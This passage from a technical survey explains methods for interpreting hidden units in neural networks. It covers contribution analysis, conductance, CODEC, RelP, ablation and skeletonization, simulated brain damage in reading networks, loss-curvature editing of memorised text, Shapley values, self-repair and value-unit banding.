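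Shultz and Oshima-Takane (1994), in *Analysis of unscaled contributions in cross connected networks*, dropped the signs and reported more interesting results. Later the same year, Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane, in *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, also replaced the correlation matrix with the covariance matrix. They compared the three versions on three tasks, training three networks on each.

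In continuous XOR, the network received two numbers and had to turn its output on if exactly one of them was high. In the arithmetic task, it had to determine whether the sum or product of two integers was greater than, less than or equal to a third. In the two-spirals task, it had to identify which of two interlocking spirals a point belonged to. Each spiral had 97 points and wound three times around the centre.

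| Task | Signed, correlation | Unsigned, correlation | Unsigned, covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous XOR | Four clusters, but no component with a clear role | Two largest components follow the inputs, third follows the answer | Largest component follows the answer, next two follow the inputs |
| Arithmetic | Components jointly separate answers and operations | Largest components follow the inputs, smaller ones share the rest | Separate components for answer, operation and each integer |
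| Two spirals | Symmetry, but no separation | Symmetry, but no separation | Two components together separate most points |

On XOR, three components of the covariance version accounted for 96.0% of the variance. The component for the answer accounted for 44.3%, and the two for the inputs accounted for 26.1% and 25.6%. On arithmetic, four components accounted for 88.9%. The largest, with 51.1%, separated "greater" from "less", and the next, with 20.2%, separated multiplication from addition.

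The correlation matrix does worse because it removes the weights. A hidden unit has only one weight to a given output unit, so its contributions to that output are its activations multiplied by a constant. Calculating correlations rescales every row of the table to the same spread, which divides out the constant. If the contributions are unsigned, this leaves an analysis of activations.

The scores for the four words confirm this. With the correlation matrix, the first component holds 90% of the variance and gives "gibe" a score of 1.89, "give" 0.64, "tint" -1.21 and "lint" -1.32, so "give" is again closest to "gibe". With the covariance matrix, the first component holds 98% of the variance and the scores, in the same order, are 2.90, -0.06, -1.18 and -1.66, so "give" is closest to "tint".

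In the spirals problem, multiplying by the target erases the distinction the network had learned. Each point on one spiral has a counterpart on the other, directly across the centre, and in the unsigned covariance analysis the two points had exactly opposite scores on every component. Their targets are also opposite, so multiplying by the target reverses the signs for one of the points and makes the two look alike.

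The evidence against slicing is weaker. Shultz and colleagues argue that a single table describes the whole network rather than small parts of it. But the XOR and spirals networks had only one output unit, so their tables could not be sliced by output, and they report no sliced analysis of the arithmetic networks for comparison. A slice is still the natural choice for a question about one output, such as a particular phoneme.

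Even the best version worked less well on unusual cases. On the spirals, the two components that separated the classes accounted for 20.7% and 9.8% of the variance, and they put 11 points from each spiral on the wrong side. The network classified all 194 points correctly, so Shultz and colleagues concluded that other components must handle these 22 points. On arithmetic, only 10% of the problems had the answer "equal". The covariance version placed those problems between "greater" and "less" for addition, but did so less clearly for multiplication.

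PCA causes the misplaced points. The output unit receives the sum of all the contributions, including one from a bias unit that acts as a threshold, and this sum puts every point on the correct side. PCA instead picks out the directions in which the contributions vary most. In the spirals network, the largest component accounted for 40.7% of the variance and followed the point's horizontal position, which on its own does little to identify the point's spiral. Contributions include the effect of the weights, but one that varies a lot may still be cancelled by others before it affects the output.

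### Slopes in place of output weights

In a deep network, most hidden units have no output weight. The simplest replacement is a slope of the kind the Jacobian lens uses, here the slope of one output with respect to the unit's activation:

$$A_j = h_j\, \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}$$

Here $h_j$ is the activation of hidden unit $j$, and $y$ is the output before any final sigmoid. In a network with one hidden layer, the slope of $y$ with respect to $h_j$ is the unit's output weight, so $A_j$ is Sanger's contribution without the sign.

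Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) point out in *How Important Is a Neuron?* that the product of activation and slope can be badly wrong when the slope changes as the activation rises from 0. Suppose an output equals a unit's activation up to 1, then stays at 1. At an activation of 2, the slope and the product are both 0, although the output depends entirely on this unit. The product can also be too large. If the output stays at 0 until the activation passes 1 and then rises one for one, an activation of 1.1 gives an output of 0.1 but a product of 1.1.

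Their solution builds on integrated gradients, a method for scoring inputs such as the pixels of an image. It starts from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, and changes it step by step into the real input $x$, adding up the effects of the steps. Dhamdhere and colleagues extended this to hidden units and named the result conductance:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\, \frac{d h_j}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

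where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. At each step, the change in the unit's activation is multiplied by the slope at that point. In the two examples above, conductance gives the correct values of 1 and 0.1. If no connections bypass a layer, the conductances of its units add up to $y(x) - y(x')$, the whole change in the output. This property is called completeness.

Completeness matters most when units interact. Suppose two hidden units go from 0 to 1 together, and the output also goes from 0 to 1. In one network the output is their product, $h_1 h_2$, so it needs both units. In another it is $h_1 + h_2 - h_1 h_2$, so either unit is enough.

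| Score for each unit | Both units needed | Either unit enough |
|---|---|---|
| Activation times slope | 1 | 0 |
| Conductance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect of removing that unit alone | 1 | 0 |

Activation times slope assigns twice the available credit in one network and none in the other. Conductance divides the credit equally in both networks but, unlike activation times slope, doesn't correctly predict the effect of removing one unit.

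The same disagreement appeared in a real network. Dhamdhere and colleagues studied an image classifier whose hidden units form filters, groups of units that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image. For 100 images, they switched off the ten filters with the highest conductance one at a time and measured the drop in the predicted class's score. The drop correlated at 0.92 with activation times slope, 0.79 with conductance and only 0.07 with activation. They argue that the test favours activation times slope because switching off one filter at a time is much like measuring a slope.

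They also switched off several filters together. Removing the filters with the highest conductance changed the network's prediction after an average of only 3.7 of the 5484 filters were gone. Internal influence, another gradient-based score, did much worse, since removing its top ten filters changed the prediction for only five of the 100 images. They don't report the same test for activation times slope, the stronger rival.

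A further test used the scores to choose filters for new classifiers that distinguished five kinds of image. With five filters chosen by conductance, the classifiers averaged 69% accuracy, compared with 57% for activation times slope and 47% for activation. With 20 filters, the averages were 88%, 84% and 60%. These results favour conductance, but as decoding evidence they show only that the chosen filters carry useful information about the classes.

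### CODEC

Scores for single units don't show which units work together. Sanger and Shultz used PCA to find this out. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder instead, and call their method CODEC. They tested it mainly on ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1000 classes.

With 1000 output units, the three-dimensional array would be very large. CODEC avoids it by measuring only the contributions to each image's top-ranked class. It calculates integrated gradients in ten steps and adds up the results across the image, which gives one contribution per channel (another name for a filter). Melander and colleagues did this for 50,000 images, then trained the sparse autoencoder on the positive contributions alone. The autoencoder learned modes, which are groups of channels that tend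 to contribute together, so that a few modes could rebuild the contributions for each image.

Contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations at every layer, and became more concentrated in later layers. Activations in ResNet-50 are never negative, but contributions can be, so a channel can be highly active and still lower the score of the chosen class. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions in some parts of an image tended to have equally large negative ones in others, but this tendency weakened in later layers. The average contributions for each class also needed more principal components to capture 95% of the variance than the average activations did, so a two-dimensional map would lose even more of the variance in contributions.

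The autoencoders rebuilt contributions and activations about equally well, accounting on average for 85% of the variance in contributions and 84% in activations. But the contribution modes matched image classes more closely, especially in the middle layers. Melander and colleagues stress that the autoencoder never saw the class labels. The comparison still somewhat favors contributions, because each one measures an effect on the class the network chose. The contribution data therefore already include the network's answer, much as Sanger's signed contributions included the target.

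Their ablation tests are more convincing. For each class, they found the mode that matched it best and removed the channels with the most weight in that mode. For the class "black widow", removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two best-matching modes, greatly reduced accuracy on black widows but had little effect on other classes. Keeping only the selected channels left a network that could recognise black widows and little else. Across all 1000 classes, contribution modes were more reliable than activation modes for finding the necessary channels, and fewer channels had to be removed before the network stopped recognising a class.

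The method also worked for the broader category of dogs. Removing the channels for modes that correlated with dogs from the later layers left the network unable to classify dogs but still able to classify most other things.

Melander and colleagues repeated the tests on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. In the deeper half of this network, removing the channels with the most weight in a class's activation mode hurt performance on other classes more than on the class itself. Some of the units that were most active for a class therefore seem to have made the network less likely to predict it. Contribution modes still identified channels that supported the class, though the effects were weaker than in ResNet-50.

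Part of the reason is that the residual stream carries information past each block of the transformer, the same kind of shortcut that Shultz and Elman faced. Removing all of a block's attention units, or all the hidden units between its attention steps, therefore lowered performance by only about 10%. The contributions of those units cannot add up to the whole output.

Melander and colleagues also applied CODEC to a network that predicts how cells in the retina respond to natural scenes. Its hidden units correlate strongly with recordings from real cells that were not used to train it. They used the modes to predict which groups of cells might act together, which experiments could test. For language models, they have so far measured only how long the contributions take to calculate.

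### How far a contribution counts as a cause

In a network with one hidden layer, a unit's contribution to an output is exactly how much the output's total would drop if the unit were removed. Setting hidden unit 2 to zero for "gibe" lowers the total from 2.40 to -4.60, a drop of 7.00, and changes the vowel. For "give", it lowers the total from -0.62 to -4.62 but doesn't change the vowel, so a unit can make a large contribution without determining the answer.

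The size and even the sign of a unit's contribution depend on the activation used for comparison. Hidden unit 2 contributes 4.00 towards a long vowel in "give" when its activation is compared with zero, but -3.00 when it is compared with its activation for "gibe". The first figure is more useful for predicting what would happen if the unit's activation were set to zero, and the second for explaining why the two words sound different.

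In a deep network, a unit's contribution is an estimate that depends on the formula and the baseline, so Melander and colleagues' description of it as a direct causal measure is too strong. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to apply integrated gradients to hidden units. The first, conductance, changes the input gradually and multiplies each small change in the unit by the slope at that step. The second also changes the input, but averages the slopes first and multiplies the average by the unit's total change. The third changes only the unit. With small enough steps, this gives the same result as removing the unit, so in the example where either unit is enough, it would give both zero.

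Arora and colleagues compared the third version with a method called RelP on Llama 3.1 8B. For each input, RelP treats some parts of the calculation as constants, including how much each token attends to the others. The rest of the network then behaves like a linear one, where activation times slope works properly. Where two changing quantities multiply each other, RelP halves the slope, so each unit gets 0.5 in the example where both are needed. However, RelP ignores any effect a unit has by redirecting attention.

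The researchers tested RelP and integrated gradients on subject-verb agreement, where the model should prefer "have" to "has" after a phrase like "The secretaries near the cars". They measured how much each neuron (a hidden unit inside a transformer layer) contributed to this preference by comparing its activations on the sentence and on a similar one that required the other verb form. They then left the neurons with the largest contributions unchanged and set all the others to their average activations. With RelP, keeping about 200 neurons preserved the model's preference almost completely, and setting only those neurons to their averages removed nearly all of it. Integrated gradients needed more neurons, even though it used ten backward passes through the network and RelP used one.

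RelP was better in almost all the settings tested, including those without a matching sentence for comparison. This is good evidence that its scores find neurons the model relies on, since the final test changed the original model and not the simplified one. It is weaker evidence that each neuron's score is correct, because a method can choose the right group of 200 neurons and still divide the credit among them badly.

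Arora and colleagues also used RelP to trace how one neuron affects another. Connections chosen by a neuron's direct effect preserved the model's behaviour better than those chosen by its total effect, which includes its effect through neurons in between. With 10% of the candidate connections, the model kept over 80% of its preference for the correct verb.

In another experiment, they asked a version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. RelP picked out 257 neurons, and the researchers selected 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They multiplied each group's activations by a constant to see whether the answer changed. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 questions of this type, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name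 the state instead of its capital.

However, changing the "state" group never altered the model's first choice, even though all six of its neurons contributed enough to be selected. Other neurons may carry the same information, as in the example where either unit is enough, or the contributions may have been too small to change the answer.

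## Removing or damaging parts of the network

A hidden unit's contribution is an estimate of how much it matters to an output. Researchers can check the estimate by ablation, removing or silencing the unit and running the network without it. Some remove one unit at a time to learn what each does. Others damage the whole network slightly and record which items it gets wrong first. Both methods give causal evidence, but the results depend a good deal on how the researcher measures errors and what value replaces the missing activation.

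### Relevance and skeletonization

In 1988 Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, defined the relevance of unit $i$ as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it:

$$\rho_i = E_{\text{without } i} - E_{\text{with } i}$$

Here $E$ is the total error on the training set. They argued that the size of a unit's outgoing weights is a poor substitute. The effects of large weights can cancel out, or the units they lead to may already be at the flat end of the sigmoid. And if a unit's activation hardly varies, a constant could replace it.

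Measuring relevance directly takes one pass through the training data for every unit, which was expensive in 1988. Mozer and Smolensky therefore gave each unit an imaginary dial $\alpha_i$ that multiplies its activation on the way to the next layer:

$$o_j = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}\,\alpha_i\, o_i\Big)$$

where $o_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ji}$ is the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$, and $f$ is the sigmoid. At $\alpha_i = 1$ the unit works normally, and at $\alpha_i = 0$ it is gone. The estimate of relevance is the rate at which the error starts to rise as the dial turns down from 1:

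$$\hat\rho_i = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha_i}\bigg|_{\alpha_i = 1}$$

One backward pass per pattern gives this slope for every unit. The estimate assumes that the error keeps rising at the same rate all the way to 0, which is rarely true.

In a small test, a network had four inputs whose correlations with the correct answer were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.0, so it needed only the first input. The weights from the inputs followed the correlations (3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and -0.01), but true relevance was 5.36 for the first input and close to zero for the rest. The weights therefore had the fault that Thornton found in cluster trees, because they reflected the statistics of the training data rather than what the network relied on. The estimates of relevance also singled out the first input, but at 0.46, less than a tenth of the true value, so the estimate is better for ranking units than for predicting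 the damage from removing them.

In skeletonization, researchers train a network, estimate each unit's relevance, remove the least relevant unit, and then repeat the process. Mozer and Smolensky tested it on a network that distinguished eastbound from westbound trains using seven features, six of which were partly correlated with direction. Either of two pairs of features was enough to determine the direction. When they trimmed the inputs from seven to two, skeletonization kept one of those pairs in all 100 runs. There are 21 possible pairs, so random trimming would succeed 9.5% of the time. Other trimming methods they tried succeeded in 50% to 90% of runs.

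### A rule and its exception

Another of their tasks had a rule and a single exception. The network had four on-off inputs, A to D, and its output had to be on if A and B were both on (the rule) or if all four inputs were off (the exception). The rule alone gives the right answer for 15 of the 16 input combinations. With two hidden units, training assigned one to the rule and the other to the exception.

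With a linear error, which sums the absolute differences between outputs and targets, the average estimated relevance over 100 runs was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. With a quadratic error, which sums the squared differences, the order reversed, with the rule unit at 0.029 and the exception unit at 0.033.

The reversal occurs because the slope of the squared error $(t-o)^2$, where $t$ is the target and $o$ the output, is proportional to the remaining error $t-o$, so a pattern the network has almost mastered hardly counts. The exception was always the last pattern the network learned. If its remaining error is 20 times that of each of the other 15 patterns, it counts 20 times as much as each of them, enough to outweigh all 15 combined.

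The definition of the dial points to a more general problem. Turning down $\alpha_i$ has the same immediate effect as shrinking all of the unit's outgoing weights together, so

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha_i} = \sum_j w_{ji}\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_{ji}}$$

Training reduces the slope of the training error to zero for every unit, however much the network needs that unit, just as the floor of a valley is flat however steep its sides are. Mozer and Smolensky largely avoided this problem by training with the quadratic error and measuring relevance with the linear error.

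Even a correct relevance score ranks the exception unit last, since only one pattern in 16 depends on it, so skeletonization would remove it first. Mozer and Smolensky considered this an advantage. They wanted to describe networks by simple rules, and said that one may prefer a simple network that is right 95% of the time to a complex one that is always right. Exceptions are easier to find by computing the change in error for each pattern separately, which shows that the network gets one pattern wrong when the exception unit is removed.

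### Damaging the reading network

Bullinaria built his reading network to study acquired dyslexia, the loss of reading ability after brain damage. In surface dyslexia, people lose the ability to read irregular words and tend to regularise them, for example by pronouncing "pint" to rhyme with "tint". Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* describes one patient, KT, who could read every regular word and non-word in a test but only 47% of irregular words. In phonological dyslexia, people can still read familiar words but not non-words.

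Bullinaria tried six forms of damage. Five of them affected some types of word significantly more than others: scaling the weights down, subtracting a constant from them, adding noise to them, removing random connections and removing random hidden units. In all five, the pattern resembled surface dyslexia rather than phonological dyslexia.

Weight scaling is the easiest form of damage to follow on the plots of output weight projections. Bullinaria multiplied every weight and threshold by the same number between 0 and 1. This flattens the sigmoids, so every hidden activation moves back towards 0.5 and every word's projections move back towards the values $A_j$ that marked the common starting point of training. In the trained network those values are large and negative, with a mean of -50.3 and a standard deviation of 10.2 across the phonemes, so all the points move roughly in parallel towards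 the corner where both projections are negative. The network outputs the phoneme with the highest total, so a word's pronunciation changes only when another phoneme's total exceeds that of the correct one.

When the network is damaged, the words whose representations were closest to a border between two sounds cross it first. These are mostly uncommon exceptions, which the network learned last. The sound on the other side is usually the regular one, so the first errors are regularisations.

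The four invented words in the table show how much the effect of damage depends on its form. Each word has a total, and a positive total means a long vowel. Adding 1.0 to every total simulates a drift towards the long vowel.

| Word | Correct vowel | Intact | 1.0 added to every total | Hidden unit 1 silenced | Hidden unit 2 silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tint | short | -2.40 | -1.40 | -2.50 | -5.40 |
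| lint | short | -2.85 | -1.85 | -3.00 | -5.35 |
| gibe | long | 2.40 | 3.40 | 1.50 | -4.60 |
| give | short | -0.62 | 0.38 | -1.50 | -4.62 |

The drift changes only "give", which now rhymes with "hive". Silencing hidden unit 2 instead causes an error on "gibe", a regular item. Silencing hidden unit 1 causes no errors and moves "give" further from the border. A drift in the opposite direction would have to exceed 2.40 to cause any error, and the first would be on "gibe". A word near the border is therefore fragile only if the damage pushes it towards the border.

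### How many hidden units make a network robust

Small networks can give contradictory results. In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Bullinaria and Chater (1993) trained a network with 16 hidden units to copy eight binary digits, but to flip the last three whenever the first four were all the same. This gave 224 patterns that followed the rule and 32 that followed the sub-rule. The table shows some of the largest differences they found in this one network.

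| Damage | Errors on rule patterns | Errors on sub-rule patterns |
|---|---|---|
| All weights scaled down | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Noise added to the weights | 21.4% | 84.4% |
| One particular hidden unit removed | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| A different hidden unit removed | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| One particular input connection removed | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| A different input connection removed | 41.5% | 0.0% |

Neuropsychologists call such a pair of opposite losses a double dissociation, and traditionally take it as evidence that the two tasks depend on separate modules of the mind. This network has no separate modules for the rule and the sub-rule, only a few units and connections that happen to matter a great deal and that, according to Bullinaria and Chater, perform no identifiable function on their own. Large differences also arose by chance more often than expected. When the researchers gave the network completely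 random weights, 85 cases in 10,000 showed a difference between rule and sub-rule errors that should occur only once in 10,000 according to a standard statistical test.

To tell whether a network is large enough to trust, Bullinaria and Chater later compared each contribution with the total:

$$C = \frac{W_{ij}P_{i\alpha}}{\sum_k W_{kj}P_{k\alpha} - \theta_j}$$

If $C$ is greater than 1, removing that one contribution reverses the sign of the total and changes the output. For "gibe", the ratio is 0.90/2.40 = 0.38 for hidden unit 1 and 7.00/2.40 = 2.9 for hidden unit 2, which is why losing hidden unit 2 makes the output wrong. A safe ratio also depends on how much damage is planned, because if $N$ random connections will be removed, contributions above $1/N$ of the total could add up to an error.

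In one simple model with the minimum number of hidden units, every pattern depended on at least one decisive contribution. The share of such patterns fell to zero only when the model had more than 150 hidden units. Bullinaria found it worrying that a robust network needs tens or even hundreds of times the minimum. His reading network has about ten times the minimum, which is rather small by that standard.

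Bullinaria explains why scaling weights can approximate removing many units. In a large network with contributions spread evenly across the hidden units, removing a random tenth of those units lowers the total input to each output unit by about a tenth, and so does multiplying the output weights by 0.9. Scaling is not random, so it gives smoother results in networks too small for the effects of random removal to average out.

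*On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) compared five kinds of damage in a model that carries out routine sequences of actions. All except weight scaling had equivalent effects. The paper also re-examined a model of knowledge about animals and artefacts. In earlier work, adding noise to the model's weights had impaired the naming of animals more than the naming of artefacts, while cutting connections had impaired both. With a different set of training items, cutting connections impaired the naming of artefacts more. The earlier result came from statistical properties of the training items, so it was not a general signature of either kind of damage.

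How often an item appears in training also affects how much damage it survives. Bullinaria trained a network with 100 hidden units on regular and irregular items, some of which appeared 20 times as often as others. The frequent irregular items were learned sooner than the rare regular ones and survived more damage. A 1993 model of English past tenses seemed to show that regular verbs are more fragile than irregular ones, but Bullinaria attributes that result to the irregular verbs appearing up to 15 times as often in training. "Pint" is at risk because it is both irregular and uncommon.

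### Memorised text and the curvature of the loss

Language models learn general patterns and individual items, including long passages that they can recite word for word. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to remove this recitation without damaging the model's other abilities. They ablated directions in the weights instead of units, and chose them by the curvature of the loss.

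Curvature measures how fast the loss (the model's training error) rises as the weights move away from their trained values. It is the natural quantity to examine next when training has brought the slope close to zero. Earlier studies had found high curvature for single memorised examples, because a small change to the weights stops the model from reciting them. Merullo and colleagues averaged over many examples and found the reverse: directions used for memorisation had lower curvature than directions shared by many examples. Suppose that each of 100 passages has a curvature of 2 along a shared direction, and that one of them is memorised and has a curvature of 10 along a direction where the others have none. The average curvature is then 2 along the shared direction and 0.1 along the memorised passage's own direction.

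Computing all the curvatures of a large model is impossible, so the researchers used an approximation called K-FAC. For a weight matrix $W$, they recorded the activations $a$ that enter it and the slopes $g$ of the loss with respect to its outputs, over about 20 million tokens of text. They averaged the products into two matrices,

$$A = \langle a a^\top\rangle, \qquad G = \langle g g^\top\rangle$$

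$A$ is the covariance matrix of PCA without the subtraction of the mean. If $v_j$ is an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\mu_j$, and $u_i$ is an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, the weight matrix splits into pieces,

$$W = \sum_{i,j} (u_i^\top W v_j)\, u_i v_j^\top$$

and the estimated curvature of each piece is $\lambda_i\mu_j$. A piece scores highly if the activations are strong along its input direction and the loss reacts strongly to its output direction. The researchers kept the highest-scoring pieces until these made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They did this in three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training data are public.

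The edit reduced the share of a set of memorised training passages that the model continued correctly from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous historical quotations, which played no part in designing the edit, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A rival method, trained on examples of what to forget, reduced the share to 6.0% for the passages but only to 60.0% for the quotations. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity (lower is better) from 19.04 to 22.84.

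A simpler edit, which split the weight matrices by singular value decomposition and used no data, performed almost as well on this model (3.0% and 17.5%, at a perplexity of 22.49). The advantage of using curvature was clearer in a smaller model, where 27.7% of the quotations survived the curvature-based edit and 39.6% survived the simpler one. It was also clearer in an image classifier. The researchers had given 10% of the classifier's training images random labels, which it could only memorise. The curvature-based edit cut its recall of those labels from 81.6% to 3.5%. The share of these images that it labelled correctly rose from 10.5% to 66.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

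The edited language model did not lose all its other abilities equally:

| Type of task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic-heavy mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning exactly but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It recalled common kinds of facts, such as a country's largest city, almost as well as the original, but its accuracy on the rarest kind, the names of companies' chief executives, was 78% lower than the original's.

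This resembles the order in which the damaged reading network lost its words, but here too regularity is confounded with frequency. Arithmetic follows strict rules, yet it was among the abilities that suffered most. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised sums or may use narrow, specialised directions for exact calculation, but they can't tell which from their results. The edit removes whatever only a few inputs use. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from Goodfire, the company behind the work, calls the edit heavy-handed and says some memorised examples may slip through. The researchers also needed some known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit, and further training might bring the memories back.

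### When units interact

Removing one unit at a time can make two units look useless when either of them would be enough.

The reply is to remove units in many combinations. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, scored units by their Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. Imagine starting with every unit removed and restoring them one by one in some order. A unit's score is the average gain in performance when it returns, over all possible orders:

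$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_R \big[V(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}) - V(S_i(R))\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of units, $R$ is an order, $S_i(R)$ is the set of units restored before unit $i$, and $V$ is the network's performance with a given set of units. Like conductance, this method gives two units 0.5 each whether either one is enough or both are needed, because each is equally likely to be the one whose return brings the gain. The scores no longer miss a redundant unit, but they don't distinguish it from an essential one. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that single scores can't show such dependence, which requires a separate analysis of pairs.

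They tested the method on networks with 200 hidden units that recognised handwritten digits. In networks trained with regularisation, a penalty on large weights, removing the 40 highest-scoring units reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 160 made no difference. Networks trained without the penalty were still 50% accurate after the top 40 were removed. In unregularised networks with about 50 hidden units, the size of a unit's weights had almost no correlation with its score, much as Mozer and Smolensky had warned.

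The number of possible orders grows too fast with the number of components to try them all. For Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 components called experts, Dixit and colleagues sampled 1000 orders, which took nearly nine days on one graphics processor. They scored the experts on simple arithmetic, then tested the model on school mathematics problems with some experts removed. The full model scored about 65% on these problems. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts lowered accuracy by only 14%. Removing a single high-scoring expert did comparable harm, and removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero. The ranking therefore carried over to a related task, although removing the lowest-scoring expert slightly improved accuracy.

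### When other parts compensate

A network may also perform well after an ablation because other parts compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this in language models recalling facts. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, which moves information between tokens, another attention layer's effect grew. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same compensation across ordinary text for single attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. It was imperfect and noisy, but it could hide the importance of the missing head.

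These models' ability to compensate for a removed component is puzzling, because their weights don't change during the test and normal use never involves removing components. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the compensating components were already active before the removal. Some components normally act against the answer that an earlier component supports. When the researcher removes the earlier component, this opposition also weakens, which looks like repair.

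They tested the idea on pairs of true and false statements that differed in one detail. In each of four language models, one or two neurons accounted for between 53% and 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. The researchers turned this signal down gradually. At a dose of $\lambda = 1$ the neurons had their normal activation, at 0 they were halfway between their values for the two statements, and at -1 they had the value for the opposite statement. For a later component $r$, the predicted contribution to the verdict is

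$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

where $\text{own}_r$ is what the component contributes without the main signal and $\gamma_r$ is a fixed number. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component is a counterweight, and moving $\lambda$ from 1 to 0 raises its contribution by the size of $\gamma_r$. A part that switched on only in an emergency would instead stay flat and then jump.

Of the 81 later components examined, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two doses in between, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model. The components with the strongest slopes tended to have the input weights most closely aligned with the main neurons' output.

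If this is right, compensation is a measurable part of the intact network, and researchers can allow for it. The evidence comes mainly from one task and from components chosen because their weights favoured or suppressed words for true and false, so it doesn't establish that all self-repair works this way. Networks can also compensate through further training. Bullinaria and Chater found that networks with spare hidden units recovered completely when retrained after damage. Skeletonization retrains after every cut, so the trimmed network may divide its computation differently from the original.

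### Unnatural activations

Silencing a unit can also put the network into a state that no input would produce. In the four-word example, hidden unit 2 is never below 0.25, so setting it to 0 tests the output layer on a value it has never received. Researchers often substitute the unit's average activation instead, or its activation for another input. With the average of 0.41, the total for "gibe" is -0.48, so it still gets the wrong vowel, but narrowly. If "give" receives the value from "gibe", its total rises to 2.38 and "give" is now the word that gets the wrong vowel. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists choices that affect the outcome of such experiments but that researchers often leave unstated, including the replacement value, the measure of performance and the set of inputs used for comparison.

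An intervention can produce an unnatural state even when every value it uses comes from a real input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that the natural activations of two units fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin. One input produces the activations $(r, 0)$ and another produces $(0, r)$. Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives $(r, r)$, which is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They also found that three common intervention methods produced unnatural activations in practice.

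The unnatural part of an altered activation has no effect on what follows if it lies in a direction that the next weights map to zero. But it can mislead the researcher if it opens a pathway that the network never normally uses. The output may then change exactly as predicted, for a reason unrelated to how the network normally works. Grant and colleagues partly addressed this problem by adding a penalty that keeps altered activations close to natural ones. In a language model with seven billion parameters, the penalty made altered activations more natural without making the intervention less accurate.

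The penalty applies equally to harmless and dangerous departures, and there is no settled test for telling them apart. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason, so there is nothing to check a test against. Repeating an experiment with several kinds of damage gives some protection. In the reading network, the exceptions were the first words to fail under five kinds of damage, and it is unlikely all five activated the same unused pathway.

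## Interpreting single units from their bands of activity

Ablation shows which answers depend on a hidden unit, but not what the unit responds to. To find that out, a researcher can run every input through the network and compare the inputs that give the unit similar activations to see what they have in common. This is easiest when the unit's activations fall into a few separate groups. In *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands* (1995), Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues found such groups, which they called bands, in a network built from an unusual kind of unit called a value unit.

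### Value units and density plots

The network consisted of value units, which Dawson and Schopflocher had introduced in 1992. A sigmoid unit's activation keeps rising as its total input rises. A value unit responds most strongly to one particular total, and less to any total above or below it:

$$a = e^{-\pi(n-\mu)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the total input and $\mu$ is the centre of the bell-shaped curve. The activation is 1 at the centre, 0.46 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.04 at a distance of 1. A single value unit can therefore detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on, which no single sigmoid unit can do. If both inputs have a weight of 1 and $\mu$ is 1, the activation is 1 when one input is on and 0.04 when both or neither are on.

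Berkeley's *What the #\$\*%! is a Subsymbol?* describes the method. After training, the researcher freezes the weights, presents every training input again and records the activation of each hidden unit. The researcher then draws a jittered density plot for each unit, with one dot per input. A dot's horizontal position shows the activation, and its height is random to keep the dots from covering one another. Bands appear as vertical stripes of dots with empty space between them.

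The researcher then looks for definite features, which are properties that all the inputs in a band share. A unary definite feature is an input unit with the same value throughout the band. A binary definite feature is a pair of input units that always have equal values, or always have opposite ones. Although these definitions are exact, the choice of bands is inexact. *Banding Analysis*, from the manual for a set of software tools, tells users to pick out the bands by hand and says its own example has "roughly 5" bands.

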